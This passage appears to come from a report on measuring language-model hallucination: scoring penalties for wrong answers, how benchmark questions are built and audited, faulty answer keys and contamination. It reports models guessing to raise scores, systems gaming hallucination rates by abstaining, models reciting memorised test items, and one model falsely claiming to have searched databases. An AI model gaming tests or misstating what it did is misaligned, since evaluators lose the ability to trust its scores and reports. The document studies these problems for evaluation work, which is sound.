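*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, contains the best-known argument against scoring by accuracy alone. Suppose a model doesn't know someone's birthday. If it guesses a random date, it has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right. When wrong answers aren't penalized, even a guess this poor has a higher expected score than abstaining. The researchers examined a selection of influential benchmarks and found that nearly all of them gave no credit for abstaining. Developers who train and select models for high scores on such tests will therefore tend to get models that guess.

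Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and tell the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. A wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a confidence threshold that the tester picks. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering beats abstaining when

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t}>0$$

Multiplying through by 1 − *t* gives *q*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *q*)*t*, or *q* > *t*. So answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point when *t* is 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent, and 9 points at 90 percent. Setting *t* to zero removes the penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

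The algebra is sound, but it describes an ideal test-taker that knows its own chances of being right and tries to maximise its score. How much developers' pursuit of benchmark scores contributes to today's hallucinations is an empirical question. In 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience, but their hallucination rates differed by 17 percentage points, so developers who face the same popular benchmarks can evidently still produce models that behave quite differently.

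The argument also doesn't apply equally to every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) endorsed it when launching the test, but added that in other tasks, such as writing new software, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. That seems right, because a programmer can often run the code and see it fail, while a reader can't tell a made-up date from a real one just by looking at it.

Kalai and colleagues also want the change made to mainstream benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. Artificial Analysis has partly done this by making AA-Omniscience 15 percent of its Intelligence Index, the composite score it uses to rank models. But another 10 percent comes from HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard exam questions on which the company counts only right answers.

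### Who sets the penalty

The Omniscience Index takes off one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 percent for answering. Jackson and colleagues chose that penalty to match the reward for a right answer. This is a natural convention, but the harm from a wrong answer depends on the use. Someone settling a bet in a pub loses little from one, while a nurse checking a dose could do great harm and would want a system that answers only when it is nearly certain.

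The choice can reverse a ranking. Here are the 2025 results again, scored per 100 questions with three different penalties:

| System | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 5 | −58 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 0 | −78 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | −10 | −109 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | −6 | −50 |
| A system that always abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Haiku ranks last of the four models with no penalty for wrong answers and first with a penalty of 3. The order of the 2026 leaders also depends on the penalty, with Fable 5.1 beating Gemini 4 Carbon only if it is less than about half a point.

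The last column isn't quite fair to the models, because their instructions didn't say that a wrong answer would lose 3 points. With that instruction, they might have abstained more. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the instructions. The tester's choice of penalty can then be somewhat arbitrary, since every system is given the rule. A tester can also run the questions at several thresholds to see whether each system adapts, and readers can then look up the threshold closest to their needs.

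The bottom row is harder to defend. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a system that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth out of 36. They reply that this hardly arises in practice, because the model that abstained most still attempted 42 percent of the questions and the next attempted 65 percent. The zero is also correct in a sense, because a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good would have been better off with no answers than with 33 of those 36 models, at least on questions this hard. But nobody wants to buy a system that never answers, so the index should be reported alongside accuracy.

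The hallucination rate is easier to game, since a system that always abstains scores 0 percent. On one leaderboard for the original questions, Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1 percent, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name suggests it has about a billion parameters. A model that small is unlikely to have reached 1 percent by knowing the answers.

The Intelligence Index has some of the same weakness. It gives AA-Omniscience 15 points, of which 10 depend on accuracy and 5 on 1 minus the hallucination rate. A system that answers nothing gets 5 points, the same as a system that answers everything and gets half of it right. A system can also lose points by learning more. In the earlier example, where Fable 5.1 learns the answers to 5 percent more of the questions and makes no new mistakes, its points from AA-Omniscience fall from about 8.4 to about 8.2. Replacing the two parts with the Net Score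 would avoid both problems.

### Knowledge or obedience

Before each question, Jackson and colleagues instructed the models to answer only if confident, and explained that abstaining was better than giving a wrong answer. A model can do badly under this instruction because its confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, or because it answers even when its confidence is low. The hallucination rate doesn't distinguish between these causes. The instruction also sets no numerical threshold for "confident", so a model that answers only when it is at least 90 percent certain and one that answers at 50 percent could both be said to follow it, but they will get very different rates.

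Testers and buyers may reasonably disagree about whether the measurement should include how well a model obeys an instruction to abstain. A company that writes its own standing instructions for a model wants to know whether the model will abstain when told to. Members of the public who type questions into a chatbot rarely add such an instruction, so a rate measured with it probably understates the errors they would see.

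A second run can show whether a model abstained on questions it could have answered. Suppose a model abstains on 400 of 1,000 questions, and the tester asks those 400 again and requires an answer. If the model gets 40 right, it was abstaining mostly on questions it couldn't answer. If it gets 240 right, it was abstaining on many questions it could answer, which a one-point penalty for a wrong answer would not have justified.

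In a 2026 SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 gained nine points of accuracy when the instructions gave no credit for abstaining. It had previously skipped a third of the questions. If it now answered all of those and its other answers stayed the same, it got roughly a quarter of them right. At that accuracy, a one-point penalty for wrong answers makes abstaining the better choice, so its earlier abstentions were mostly justified.

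Checking for the opposite fault, answering too readily, requires only the share of attempted answers that are wrong. A model that answers only when it has at least a 75 percent chance of being right, and judges its chances correctly, should be wrong on no more than a quarter of its attempts. With a threshold of 50 percent, the limit is half. By the 50 percent standard, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 both answered too readily in 2025, since more than half of their attempted answers were wrong, though this can't be seen from Haiku's low hallucination rate.

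### When some errors matter more

Every measure so far gives each wrong answer the same weight. That matters little in a trivia quiz, where all errors are about equally serious, but it can mislead badly when some errors are more serious than others.

Suppose a pharmacy chain tests two assistants on 1,000 customer questions each. The first makes 40 errors, all about things like opening hours. The second makes 20, of which 15 are about opening hours and 5 are about doses. If all errors count equally, the second assistant's error rate is 2 percent, half the first's 4 percent. But if a wrong dose counts as *w* ordinary errors, the second assistant's total is 15 + 5*w*, which exceeds the first's 40 when *w* is greater than 5. Few pharmacists would set *w* as low as 5, so most would rank the second assistant as worse.

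Resaro suggested this kind of severity weighting for future tests of the airline's search assistant. But someone has to choose the weights, and a vendor and a patient would choose different ones. Graders must also judge how much each error matters, and two graders who agree that a dose is wrong may disagree about whether it is dangerous.

A simpler method is to set a single threshold for what counts as an error. The EBU's broadcasters did this when they counted only "significant" issues. Artificial Analysis also uses a single threshold, but with a much harsher penalty, in its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Agents produce legal documents for 120 tasks, and three judge models check each document against a list of requirements. A task's score is the share of judges that find every requirement met, so a memo that satisfies two of the three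 would normally score 0.67, but any "material" hallucination reduces the score to zero.

This suits work that a lawyer would have to discard after finding one invented precedent. But it loses information, because a memo with one invention scores the same as a memo with ten, and a zero may instead mean that the memo was honest but incomplete. Scores also depend on how each tester defines "material". If one tester counts a misdated letter as material and another doesn't, they will report different scores for identical work.

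Where nobody has rated the errors by severity, results by subject are a rough substitute. AA-Omniscience covers six fields, including health, law and software engineering, and Jackson and colleagues found that models from three different developers led in different fields. The health scores would be more useful to a hospital than the overall average, which counts a wrong answer about a programming language as much as one about a drug. Where someone has rated the errors, the tester can publish the number at each level of severity next to any weighted total. The pharmacy chain could then see the five wrong doses and decide how much weight to give them.

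## Building questions with answers that can be trusted

All of these rates are accurate only if the answer key is right. If 3 percent of the reference answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will appear to get 3 percent of them wrong, and a system that errs on 2 percent will appear to err on about 5. OpenAI estimated an error rate of roughly 3 percent for SimpleQA's reference answers when it released the test in 2024, even though it had checked the questions carefully.

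### One question, from rough draft to finished item

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain how OpenAI built SimpleQA and give examples of faulty questions that its checks missed. One was about the year in which John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was on show at the Pacific National Exhibition, an annual fair in Vancouver. The car was there in both 2014 and 2015, so the question had no single correct answer.

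Suppose a tester starts with an even worse version, "When was John Lennon's car in Vancouver?" A careful procedure would improve it as follows.

1. Decide which questions the test should represent. This one might belong in a test of what music fans ask, but not in a test of an assistant for nurses.
2. Choose the sources. The fair's own records are better evidence than a fan page, and a second source that didn't copy the first makes the evidence stronger.
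3. Write the question so that it names the object, the event and the kind of answer wanted: "In what year did the Pacific National Exhibition show John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce?"
4. Look for a second right answer. This is easy to miss, because a writer who has found a page about the 2014 show has no obvious reason to search for another.
5. Have someone else answer the question without seeing the key. If that person finds 2015, the disagreement exposes the fault, and the writer can revise the question: "In which two years of the 2010s did the Pacific National Exhibition show John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce?" Naming the decade keeps the answer valid if the fair ever shows the car again.
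6. Put the question to several models to see how hard it is.
7. Ask an expert to review it. Someone who knows the car's history could say whether the fair showed the original or a replica, and whether it was there in any other year of the decade.
8. Record the date of the last check, together with the sources and the grading rule. Here the rule has to cover a reply that gives only 2014.

The finished question is sound, but it's a little easier because it reveals that there were two showings. Many repairs make questions easier in this way, since the details that rule out a second answer also help the system find the intended one.

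The population chosen in step 1 determines what the final rate describes. For the quiz in Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues started with questions that many users had shown interest in, then kept only those that were hard for models. Artificial Analysis chose the six fields of AA-Omniscience partly because they account for 44 percent of US wages. Both choices are reasonable, but neither gives a sample of what people ask chatbots in an ordinary week.

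Short questions are also a poor proxy for longer requests, even when the facts are the same. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, asked 16 models for facts one at a time and again as part of more complex queries, and found that the answers differed systematically. For example, a model might give Einstein's date of birth correctly when asked for it, but fail to give the same date in an account of his life.

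### Human writers

OpenAI's annotators had to write SimpleQA questions that each had only one right answer, which could not change over time. They could not ask "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. They had to ask "which city" or "which company" instead. To keep the answer from changing, a question about a character's partner in the television series *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. OpenAI did not let annotators add "as of 2023" to questions, because it thought this would make the questions contrived.

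A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first answer. OpenAI dropped a question if the two answers differed, if the second annotator thought the question had several answers or that its answer would go out of date, or if all the sources came from one website.

As a final check, a third annotator answered 1,000 of the surviving questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read all 56. The grader was wrong in 15 cases and the annotator in 13, which left 28 questions with real faults, or 2.8 percent of the 1,000. One was about the distance between two cities but didn't specify by road or by air. Another was about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve, and two reputable websites give different answers.

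This check finds only faults that lead the third annotator to a different answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so a wrong date there could easily have misled all three people.

Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) repaired the set in *SimpleQA Verified*, keeping fewer than a quarter of its questions.

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
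|---|---|---|
| Another question used the same source page | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Another question was very similar | 431 | 2,664 |
| The source's publisher restricts AI companies' use of its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Too many questions on the same topic or with the same type of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous | 145 | 1,073 |
| Leading models all answered correctly | 73 | 1,000 |

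The original set included 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities, a repetition that Haas and colleagues suspect resulted from the annotators' incentives. A model could lose nearly 3 percent of the marks by getting only these questions wrong.

Only the 145 removals in the fifth row concern doubtful answers. They make up 12 percent of the questions left at that stage, four times OpenAI's estimate of the error rate. The two figures aren't comparable, because sources can conflict even when the answer key is right. Haas and colleagues had also favoured hard questions in the earlier steps, which probably raised the share of wrong keys, since a wrong key makes a question look hard.

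They also replaced many single figures with ranges. The original grading rules marked a model wrong for saying that Edinburgh Castle had 2,111,532 visitors in 2018, because the key was 2,111,578. The new key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. The general rule is an exact match for small counts, a margin of about 1 percent for medium-sized quantities, and 5 percent for very large ones. This is fairer to a model that learned a slightly different count, but it's generous for a question that asks for the "exact number" of visitors, and a model that made up a plausible figure could pass.

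Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which in this test combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on attempted ones, rose from 54.0 to 58.4 after Haas and colleagues dealt with conflicting sources and added the ranges. The model stayed the same, so the increase came entirely from the changes to the test. Removing the easiest questions then lowered the score to 55.6.

Google had an interest in the outcome because its own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came first on the repaired questions. But the repairs did not create Gemini's lead over GPT-5. Gemini also came first on OpenAI's original questions, where it led GPT-5 by 4.6 points, compared with 3.3 on the repaired ones.

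### A question-writing agent

Artificial Analysis built an agent on GPT-5 to draft, filter and revise the 6,000 specialist questions in AA-Omniscience, because writing them by hand would have taken a long time. The questions cover 42 topics, and people only reviewed and validated them. Jackson and colleagues give four examples of how the agent handled faulty drafts.

| Draft | Fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
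| Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law? | Several cases fit | "Which Privy Council case decided in 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" |
| What error appears in "the example of super.prop"? | The reader can't see the example | "What JavaScript error type is thrown when using the delete operator on super.prop?" |
| How much would the Bingham Canyon mine produce at full capacity, at a given copper price? | Ambiguous | Discarded |
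| On what date did someone last modify the Python 3.13 documentation? | It tests knowledge of a document, not of the subject | Discarded |

The first revision is a clear improvement, but it still assumes that the Privy Council decided only one such case in 2020. An agent can't confirm that from a passage about one case. Someone would have to search the court's other decisions from that year, just as someone would have to check the other years of the Vancouver fair. Jackson and colleagues don't estimate how many of their answer keys are wrong, so readers can't tell how often such assumptions fail.

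For most questions, they did estimate when the answer first became public, which helps a tester judge whether a model could have learned it in training. Fewer than 2 percent of the questions became answerable only in 2025. An answer can go out of date when a law or a software setting changes, so a tester also needs the date on which someone last confirmed it.

### Questions generated from an official website

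A third method has a model turn a whole body of official text into questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) used 2,781 pages of gov.uk, the British government's website. Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter model Qwen 2.5 wrote questions that a member of the public might ask about each page. For each question, it also described an imaginary asker and wrote an expected answer, with instructions to use only the page. To make the questions sound natural, the researchers drew on the style of real posts from online forums, mainly Reddit. After removing faulty output, they had 22,066 question-answer pairs, which they named CitizenQuery-UK.

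A government website is a good source because it is the authority on the government's own rules, so the tester rarely has to choose between conflicting sources. But the answer key is still a model's paraphrase of the page, which can contain mistakes. In one sample item printed in the paper, an imaginary employer who is under 18 asks for help with paying an employee's tax refund. According to the expected answer, the refund will typically arrive "within 3 weeks, but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details. Ten days is less than three weeks, so at least part of this answer is garbled.

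Three people reviewed the same 100 pairs twice. The researchers used feedback to improve the instructions for generating the rest, but they don't report how many faults the reviewers found. Even if a random sample of 100 contains no faults, as much as 3 percent of the whole set, or about 660 items, could still plausibly be faulty.

The researchers tested 11 models on parts of the set, splitting each reply into claims and checking them against the expected answer. When the models saw no example answers, their average scores ranged from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, on a scale from 0 to 1. Results varied widely from question to question, so a good average did not mean a model was dependable.

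Haiku's score looks suspiciously high. Its replies contained about 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, which are only about 500 characters long. Under the scoring formula, a score of 0.87 means the judge, a small model with 8 billion parameters, counted at least three-quarters of Haiku's claims as supported by the expected answers. Some of the claims may have repeated each other, and the judge may also have passed claims that weren't in the expected answers.

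None of the three papers gives a cost per item, but the amount of human work differs greatly. SimpleQA needed at least two people for each question, plus the time they spent on questions that OpenAI later dropped. Artificial Analysis needed only reviewers. The CitizenQuery team has released software that can build a similar set from another government's website once someone supplies the address. Models have made writing questions cheap, but checking the answers still takes people, so an outside tester with a small budget should probably spend most of it on checking. A model could draft more questions than the test needs, and people could then answer them independently, as OpenAI's second annotators did.

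### How difficulty filters change the rate

The people who wrote SimpleQA's questions saw how four OpenAI models answered each draft, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. Such filters are useful because a test can't separate models that all score 99 percent. But models make errors more often on filtered questions than in ordinary use, and the filter can be unfair to the models whose answers it relied on.

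Suppose models A and B each get 200 of 1,000 typical questions wrong, including 100 that both miss. If a tester keeps only the 200 questions that A got wrong, A's error rate on this set is 100 percent and B's is 50 percent, although both have an error rate of 20 percent on typical questions.

Real filters are milder, because they usually involve several models and keep some questions that one or more of them got right. Wei and colleagues checked whether their filter had produced a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which played no part in the filtering and answered 29 percent correctly, compared with 38 percent for GPT-4o. But there was no unfiltered set for comparison, so we can't tell how much the filter lowered GPT-4o's score.

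SimpleQA Verified offers some indirect evidence that filtering questions with a model lowers the scores of that model and its close relatives. Haas and colleagues filtered with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the original, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which came after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. These were the only statistically significant falls among 13 models. But Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 1.4 points, which could be chance. Haas and colleagues don't attribute any of the falls to the filter, and they also changed the mix of topics and answer types, so the evidence is only suggestive.

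A tester can avoid much of the problem by setting aside a random sample before filtering and reporting the error rate on both sets. The random sample gives a better estimate of errors in ordinary use if the original questions were typical, and the filtered set shows differences among the strongest models. If possible, the ranking should also exclude the models used for filtering.

When a model writes the questions, the bias can instead favor that model. Suppose GPT-5 misreads a passage and writes a wrong answer key. When it later takes the test, it may make the same mistake and get credit for it, while a model that answers correctly loses a mark. A model is also unlikely to write questions about details it misses in a source. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a related risk, that the structure and wording of their questions might suit GPT-5 and similar models.

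GPT-5 did not obviously benefit. Its overall index in Jackson and colleagues' 2025 results was below zero despite its high accuracy, which rules out an overwhelming advantage, but it might have scored even lower on questions by another writer. A tester could check this by having a different developer's model write a second set from the same sources and seeing whether the ranking changes. Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models to write future versions, which would at least spread the bias.

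### Questions that should go unanswered

The models tested on CitizenQuery-UK almost never abstained. When they were given no example answers, the highest abstention rate was 1.4 percent. The Open Data Institute, the London organisation behind the project, concludes that AI is "not brave enough" to admit ignorance, and says that no advice is better than bad advice on the topics tested. The second point is fair, but every question in the set is supposed to have an answer on gov.uk, so an ideal system would never abstain. To measure whether a system abstains when it should, a test also needs questions that the system should not answer.

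The simplest way to build a question with a trustworthy answer is to ask about something made up. A tester can invent a medicine, for example, and ask about its side effects. Any side effects the system describes are then hallucinated, and the only research the tester has to do is check that no real medicine has that name. These questions are easy to produce in large numbers, and the correct response is easy to define. The system should say that it doesn't know of the medicine or that the medicine doesn't seem to exist.

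A system may learn to spot invented items. An invented name may have no associations for the model, which could make abstaining easier. A real but obscure person may be a harder test. The model may have seen the name in training, perhaps in a list of players or a footnote, and learned enough to produce a believable biography but not a true one. Testing with real but obscure items is also closer to ordinary use, because people ask about them far more often than about invented ones. The benchmark HalluHard examines, in conversations, whether models really do worse on obscure items than on invented ones.

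Questions about obscure facts take more work to build. There may be only one or two sources, so a second annotator can do little to verify the reference answer. Both giving the right answer and abstaining can count as correct, and graders have trouble with replies that fall between the two.

Haas and colleagues found several such replies when they looked for cases that OpenAI's automatic grader marked inconsistently. One question asks for the full name of Juan Guzmán, a Colombian footballer born in 1988. A model replied that it couldn't find him in the football databases it had access to, and suggested that he might have played at a lower level. This reply is probably best treated as an abstention. But if the model had no search tool, as the test's designers intended, its claim to have looked in databases was itself a hallucination.

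Another question is how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department. The answer key gives seven. The model replied that the series doesn't give an exact number. If the key is right, this reply is a false claim about the series, even though it sounds like an abstention. A grading rule that treats all such replies as abstentions will miss these errors.

### Test data for one organisation's application

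Most of these methods are for testing what a model knows about the world. But a test of one company's customer service assistant needs questions about that company's products and policies. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance for such tests. It builds on the Singapore pilot and a consultation with more than 60 companies.

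The kit especially recommends questions that users are likely to ask often and questions where an error could do serious harm, such as those about a medicine's dose. The wording should match how people will use the application. For example, a chatbot that holds free conversations needs more than multiple-choice questions, and the test should include novices as well as confident users. IMDA also advises testers to vary the difficulty and involve subject experts, especially for medical and legal applications.

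If the application answers from a collection of documents, the tester can write questions from those documents or have a program generate them. The tester then knows which document the application's search should find for each question, so they can check the search as well as the answer. IMDA warns that this works only if no other document contains the answer. For example, if a question is written from a company's staff handbook but the company's website also gives the refund period, an application that finds the website has not made a mistake.

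The kit suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. That is enough to reveal common faults, but not rare ones. If an application gets 1 percent of questions wrong, a random set of 50 has a 60 percent chance of producing no errors, and a set of 200 has a 13 percent chance. The kit is too optimistic about very rare failures. It says that about 10,000 prompts would detect a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence, but the chance of seeing even one failure would be only 63 percent. Reaching 99.99 percent would take about 92,000 prompts.

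In one of the kit's case studies, Resaro built variety into a modest test set of 400 samples. It was testing FinMate, a tool from the Singapore firm Tookitaki that summarises alerts about possible money laundering for investigators. Of the samples, 200 were in English, 100 were in Mandarin, and the other 100 contained realistic flaws, such as missing values and inconsistent numbers. Flawed records are a good test for hallucination because a summariser may fill a gap with a likely value.

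The test set for an application with a limited purpose also needs questions outside that purpose, which the application should refuse or answer with a standard message. If the message is always the same, a program can check for it word for word. Otherwise, an LLM judge can decide whether the reply amounts to a refusal. The most informative questions are close to the boundary of the application's purpose. IMDA suggests, for example, asking a flight-booking assistant to book a hotel or cancel somebody else's ticket.

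Singapore's Government Technology Agency has a free tool, KnowOrNot, that creates another kind of unanswerable question. It generates questions and answers from a collection of documents, then removes the relevant information one piece at a time and checks whether the model still answers. A model that still answers correctly may have learned the answer in training, so the tester has to decide beforehand whether the test measures truth or grounding in the documents.

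## How test sets go wrong after they are built

Even a carefully built test set needs maintenance. Errors in the answer key that the first checks missed distort results more as systems improve. Correct answers go out of date, and questions spread to places where models can learn them or look them up. Eventually the best systems may answer nearly every question correctly, leaving their scores too close to show which is better.

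| Fault | Symptom | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Strong systems agree with each other but not with the key | People answer the disputed questions again, plus a random sample of the rest | Correct or remove the question and rescore old answers |
| Aged answers | Systems with newer information lose marks on facts that change | Look up the current answer | Date each answer, then update or retire it |
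| Contamination | A model recites test items, or its search logs show the test's own pages | Compare scores on old and new questions, and read the logs | Replace questions, restrict access, block pages |
| Saturation | The leading systems have almost the same score | Read the remaining failures | Add harder questions or stop using the test for rankings |

### The arithmetic of wrong keys

Suppose the answer key is wrong for 30 of a test's 1,000 questions, which is the 3 percent rate that OpenAI estimated for SimpleQA. A system that gives false answers to 2 percent of the questions makes about 20 real errors. It also gives the true answer to about 29 of the 30 badly keyed questions, and the grader marks those answers wrong. The system therefore appears to make about 49 errors, of which about 29 are errors in the answer key.

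If *e* is the true error rate and *k* is the share of wrong keys, then

$$\text{measured error rate} = e + k(1-e)$$

With 3 percent of the keys wrong, systems of different quality would get these results on 1,000 questions:

| True error rate | Real errors | True answers marked wrong | Share of apparent errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 24 | 11% |
| 10% | 100 | 27 | 21% |
| 2% | 20 | 29 | 60% |
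| 0.5% | 5 | 30 | 86% |

Errors in the answer key add roughly the same amount to the measured error rate in every row, but stronger systems make fewer real errors, so a key that was accurate enough for testing weak systems is too inaccurate for testing strong ones. If a developer halves a system's true error rate from 2 to 1 percent, the measured rate falls only from 4.9 to 4.0 percent.

The formula assumes that a system never gives the same wrong answer as the one in the key. If it does, perhaps because both answers came from the same faulty web page, the grader marks a hallucination as correct.

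Some popular tests contain more faulty questions than the best systems make errors. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) searched parts of fifteen benchmarks for questions on which several models disagreed with the answer key. On four of them, including the school mathematics test GSM8K and TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement, the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates reported for leading models. Those counts are minimums because the method misses a faulty question if every model gives the same wrong answer as the key.

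Faults also spread when testers build new sets from old ones. According to *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), errors in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, carried over into its successor, MMLU-Pro, even though its builders had re-annotated part of it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found the same pattern elsewhere, and one faulty label sometimes reappeared in many generated variants of a question. Correcting the original doesn't correct the copies, so testers who borrow questions have to check them again.

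### Which questions the auditors checked

Rechecking every question takes a lot of work, so most auditors start with those that look suspicious. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) examined sets of factual claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by evidence, and rechecked examples where at least one model's verdict differed from the human label. Two annotators read the model's reasoning and judged whether it was correct and whether anything in the example was debatable. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous examples to a separate set, so that testers would not score systems on examples that informed people disagree about.

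This is an efficient way to find faults but a poor way to estimate how common they are. Two OpenAI audits of coding tests, in which a model must fix or extend real software, show why. Hidden test programs check the model's code, and they can reject a correct program just as a wrong answer key can reject a true answer.

SWE-bench Verified is a test set of 500 coding tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 percent). In one task, a hidden test required a function named `get_annotation`, but the task description never mentioned that name.

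The audit found faults in 82 of the 138 tasks it examined, which is 59 percent of those tasks and 16 percent of the full set of 500. Nobody examined the other 362, so the rate for the whole set is unknown. If 5 percent of those were also faulty, the total would be about 100, or 20 percent of the set. Auditing a random sample of the 362 would have allowed a proper estimate. It could also have revealed tests that are too lenient, which rarely turn up in a sample of failures because they let bad programs pass.

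The second audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automatic filter to screen all 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, and the filter flagged 286. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks (27 percent of the public set) to be broken, and a separate review by engineers, five per task, put the number at 249 (34 percent). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30 percent. These percentages correctly use the whole public set as the denominator, although the 445 tasks that the filter passed got no deep review. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew the recommendation.

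By then the best pass rate on the public set was 80.3 percent. If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for at most about 70 points, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain some of those passes. Some of the original fixes may also have been in the model's training data.

Some auditors try to scale the results from a biased sample to the whole test set. *UGMathBench* (2025), a test of undergraduate mathematics, found 19 bad problems in a sample of 300 drawn from those a model had got wrong at least once. That is 6 percent of the sample, but the paper estimates only 2.7 percent for the full test. It adds that the bad problems don't affect its main claims because no model can solve them. That is fair for ranking models, since they all lose the same marks, but not for measuring a model's true error rate.

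The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed all of FrontierMath, its test of original problems by mathematicians, the hardest of which make up "Tier 4". In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. As of the 12 June update, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42 percent in total, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Earlier human reviews had suggested an error rate of about one in twenty, according to *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied.

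Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores rose across the board after the corrections, while the ranking stayed similar. Digital Applied reports that GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4 rose from about 35 percent to 72.5 percent, and attributes most of the gain to the corrections. The gain is about a dozen problems, and Epoch AI corrected exactly twelve in Tier 4. The corrections could explain nearly all of it only if the model had failed all twelve before and solved all twelve afterwards, so different settings or luck probably contributed too.

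### Answers that have aged

An answer key that was correct when written can also become wrong when the facts change. If a tester had written the question "Who is Britain's prime minister?" in June 2026, with "Keir Starmer" as the answer, the grader would have marked the correct answer wrong from July.

Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, checked five older sets of factual questions for outdated answers. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and had a program search the web for the current answers. Among these questions, the share with outdated answers by July 2025 ranged from 24 percent in Natural Questions to 64 percent in BoolQ. One outdated answer named China as the most populous country, though India has since overtaken it.

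Age alone doesn't explain the differences. TruthfulQA, from 2022, had a larger share of outdated answers than Natural Questions, from 2019. Some of the apparent ageing is also noise, because a manual check found that only about 90 percent of the search program's answers were right.

The researchers also counted how often a model gave the current answer but was marked wrong because the answer key was outdated. For most combinations of model and test, this happened on more than 10 percent of the time-sensitive questions. If a fifth of a test's questions were time-sensitive and this happened on 12 percent of them, it would add 2.4 percentage points to the measured error rate.

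GPT-4o-mini had the highest figure on four of the five sets, which Jiang and colleagues took as a sign that newer models are affected more. But GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so its high figures may come from using the same model for both tasks. On Natural Questions, it supposedly gave the current answer to nearly every question with an outdated answer key, which seems too good for a small model from 2024.

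BoolQ supplies a passage with each question, which makes outdated answers harder to correct. When a model could see the passage, its answers moved away from current facts and towards the outdated answer key. That is correct behaviour in a grounding test. A tester who updates the key must therefore either also update the passage or say that the test measures fidelity to an old document.

For each question about the world, the tester should record the date the answer became true, the date it was last checked and, where possible, a date for the next check. The next check can be scheduled around a known event, such as an election or an annual price change. A tester who can't keep the answers current should at least report results on time-sensitive questions separately.

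### Questions the model has met before

A test set is contaminated when its items or their answers appear in a model's training data or in pages the model can look up during the test. The clearest sign is that a model can recite them. In its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task to see what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of the original fixes for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and solution from its ID number alone.

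Reciting test questions proves that a model has seen them, but it doesn't show how much that raised the model's score. Measuring the effect requires new questions that are as hard as the old ones. According to the blog tianpan.co (2026), one research team rebuilt TruthfulQA this way and found that, among twenty models, scores on the original were inflated by 16 points in the worst case.

A simpler method compares a model's accuracy on questions about events before and after its training data ended, on the theory that a drop reveals memorised answers. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this can mislead, because questions written by a language model and fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material produced very different patterns over time. A drop may therefore come from how the tester wrote the questions.

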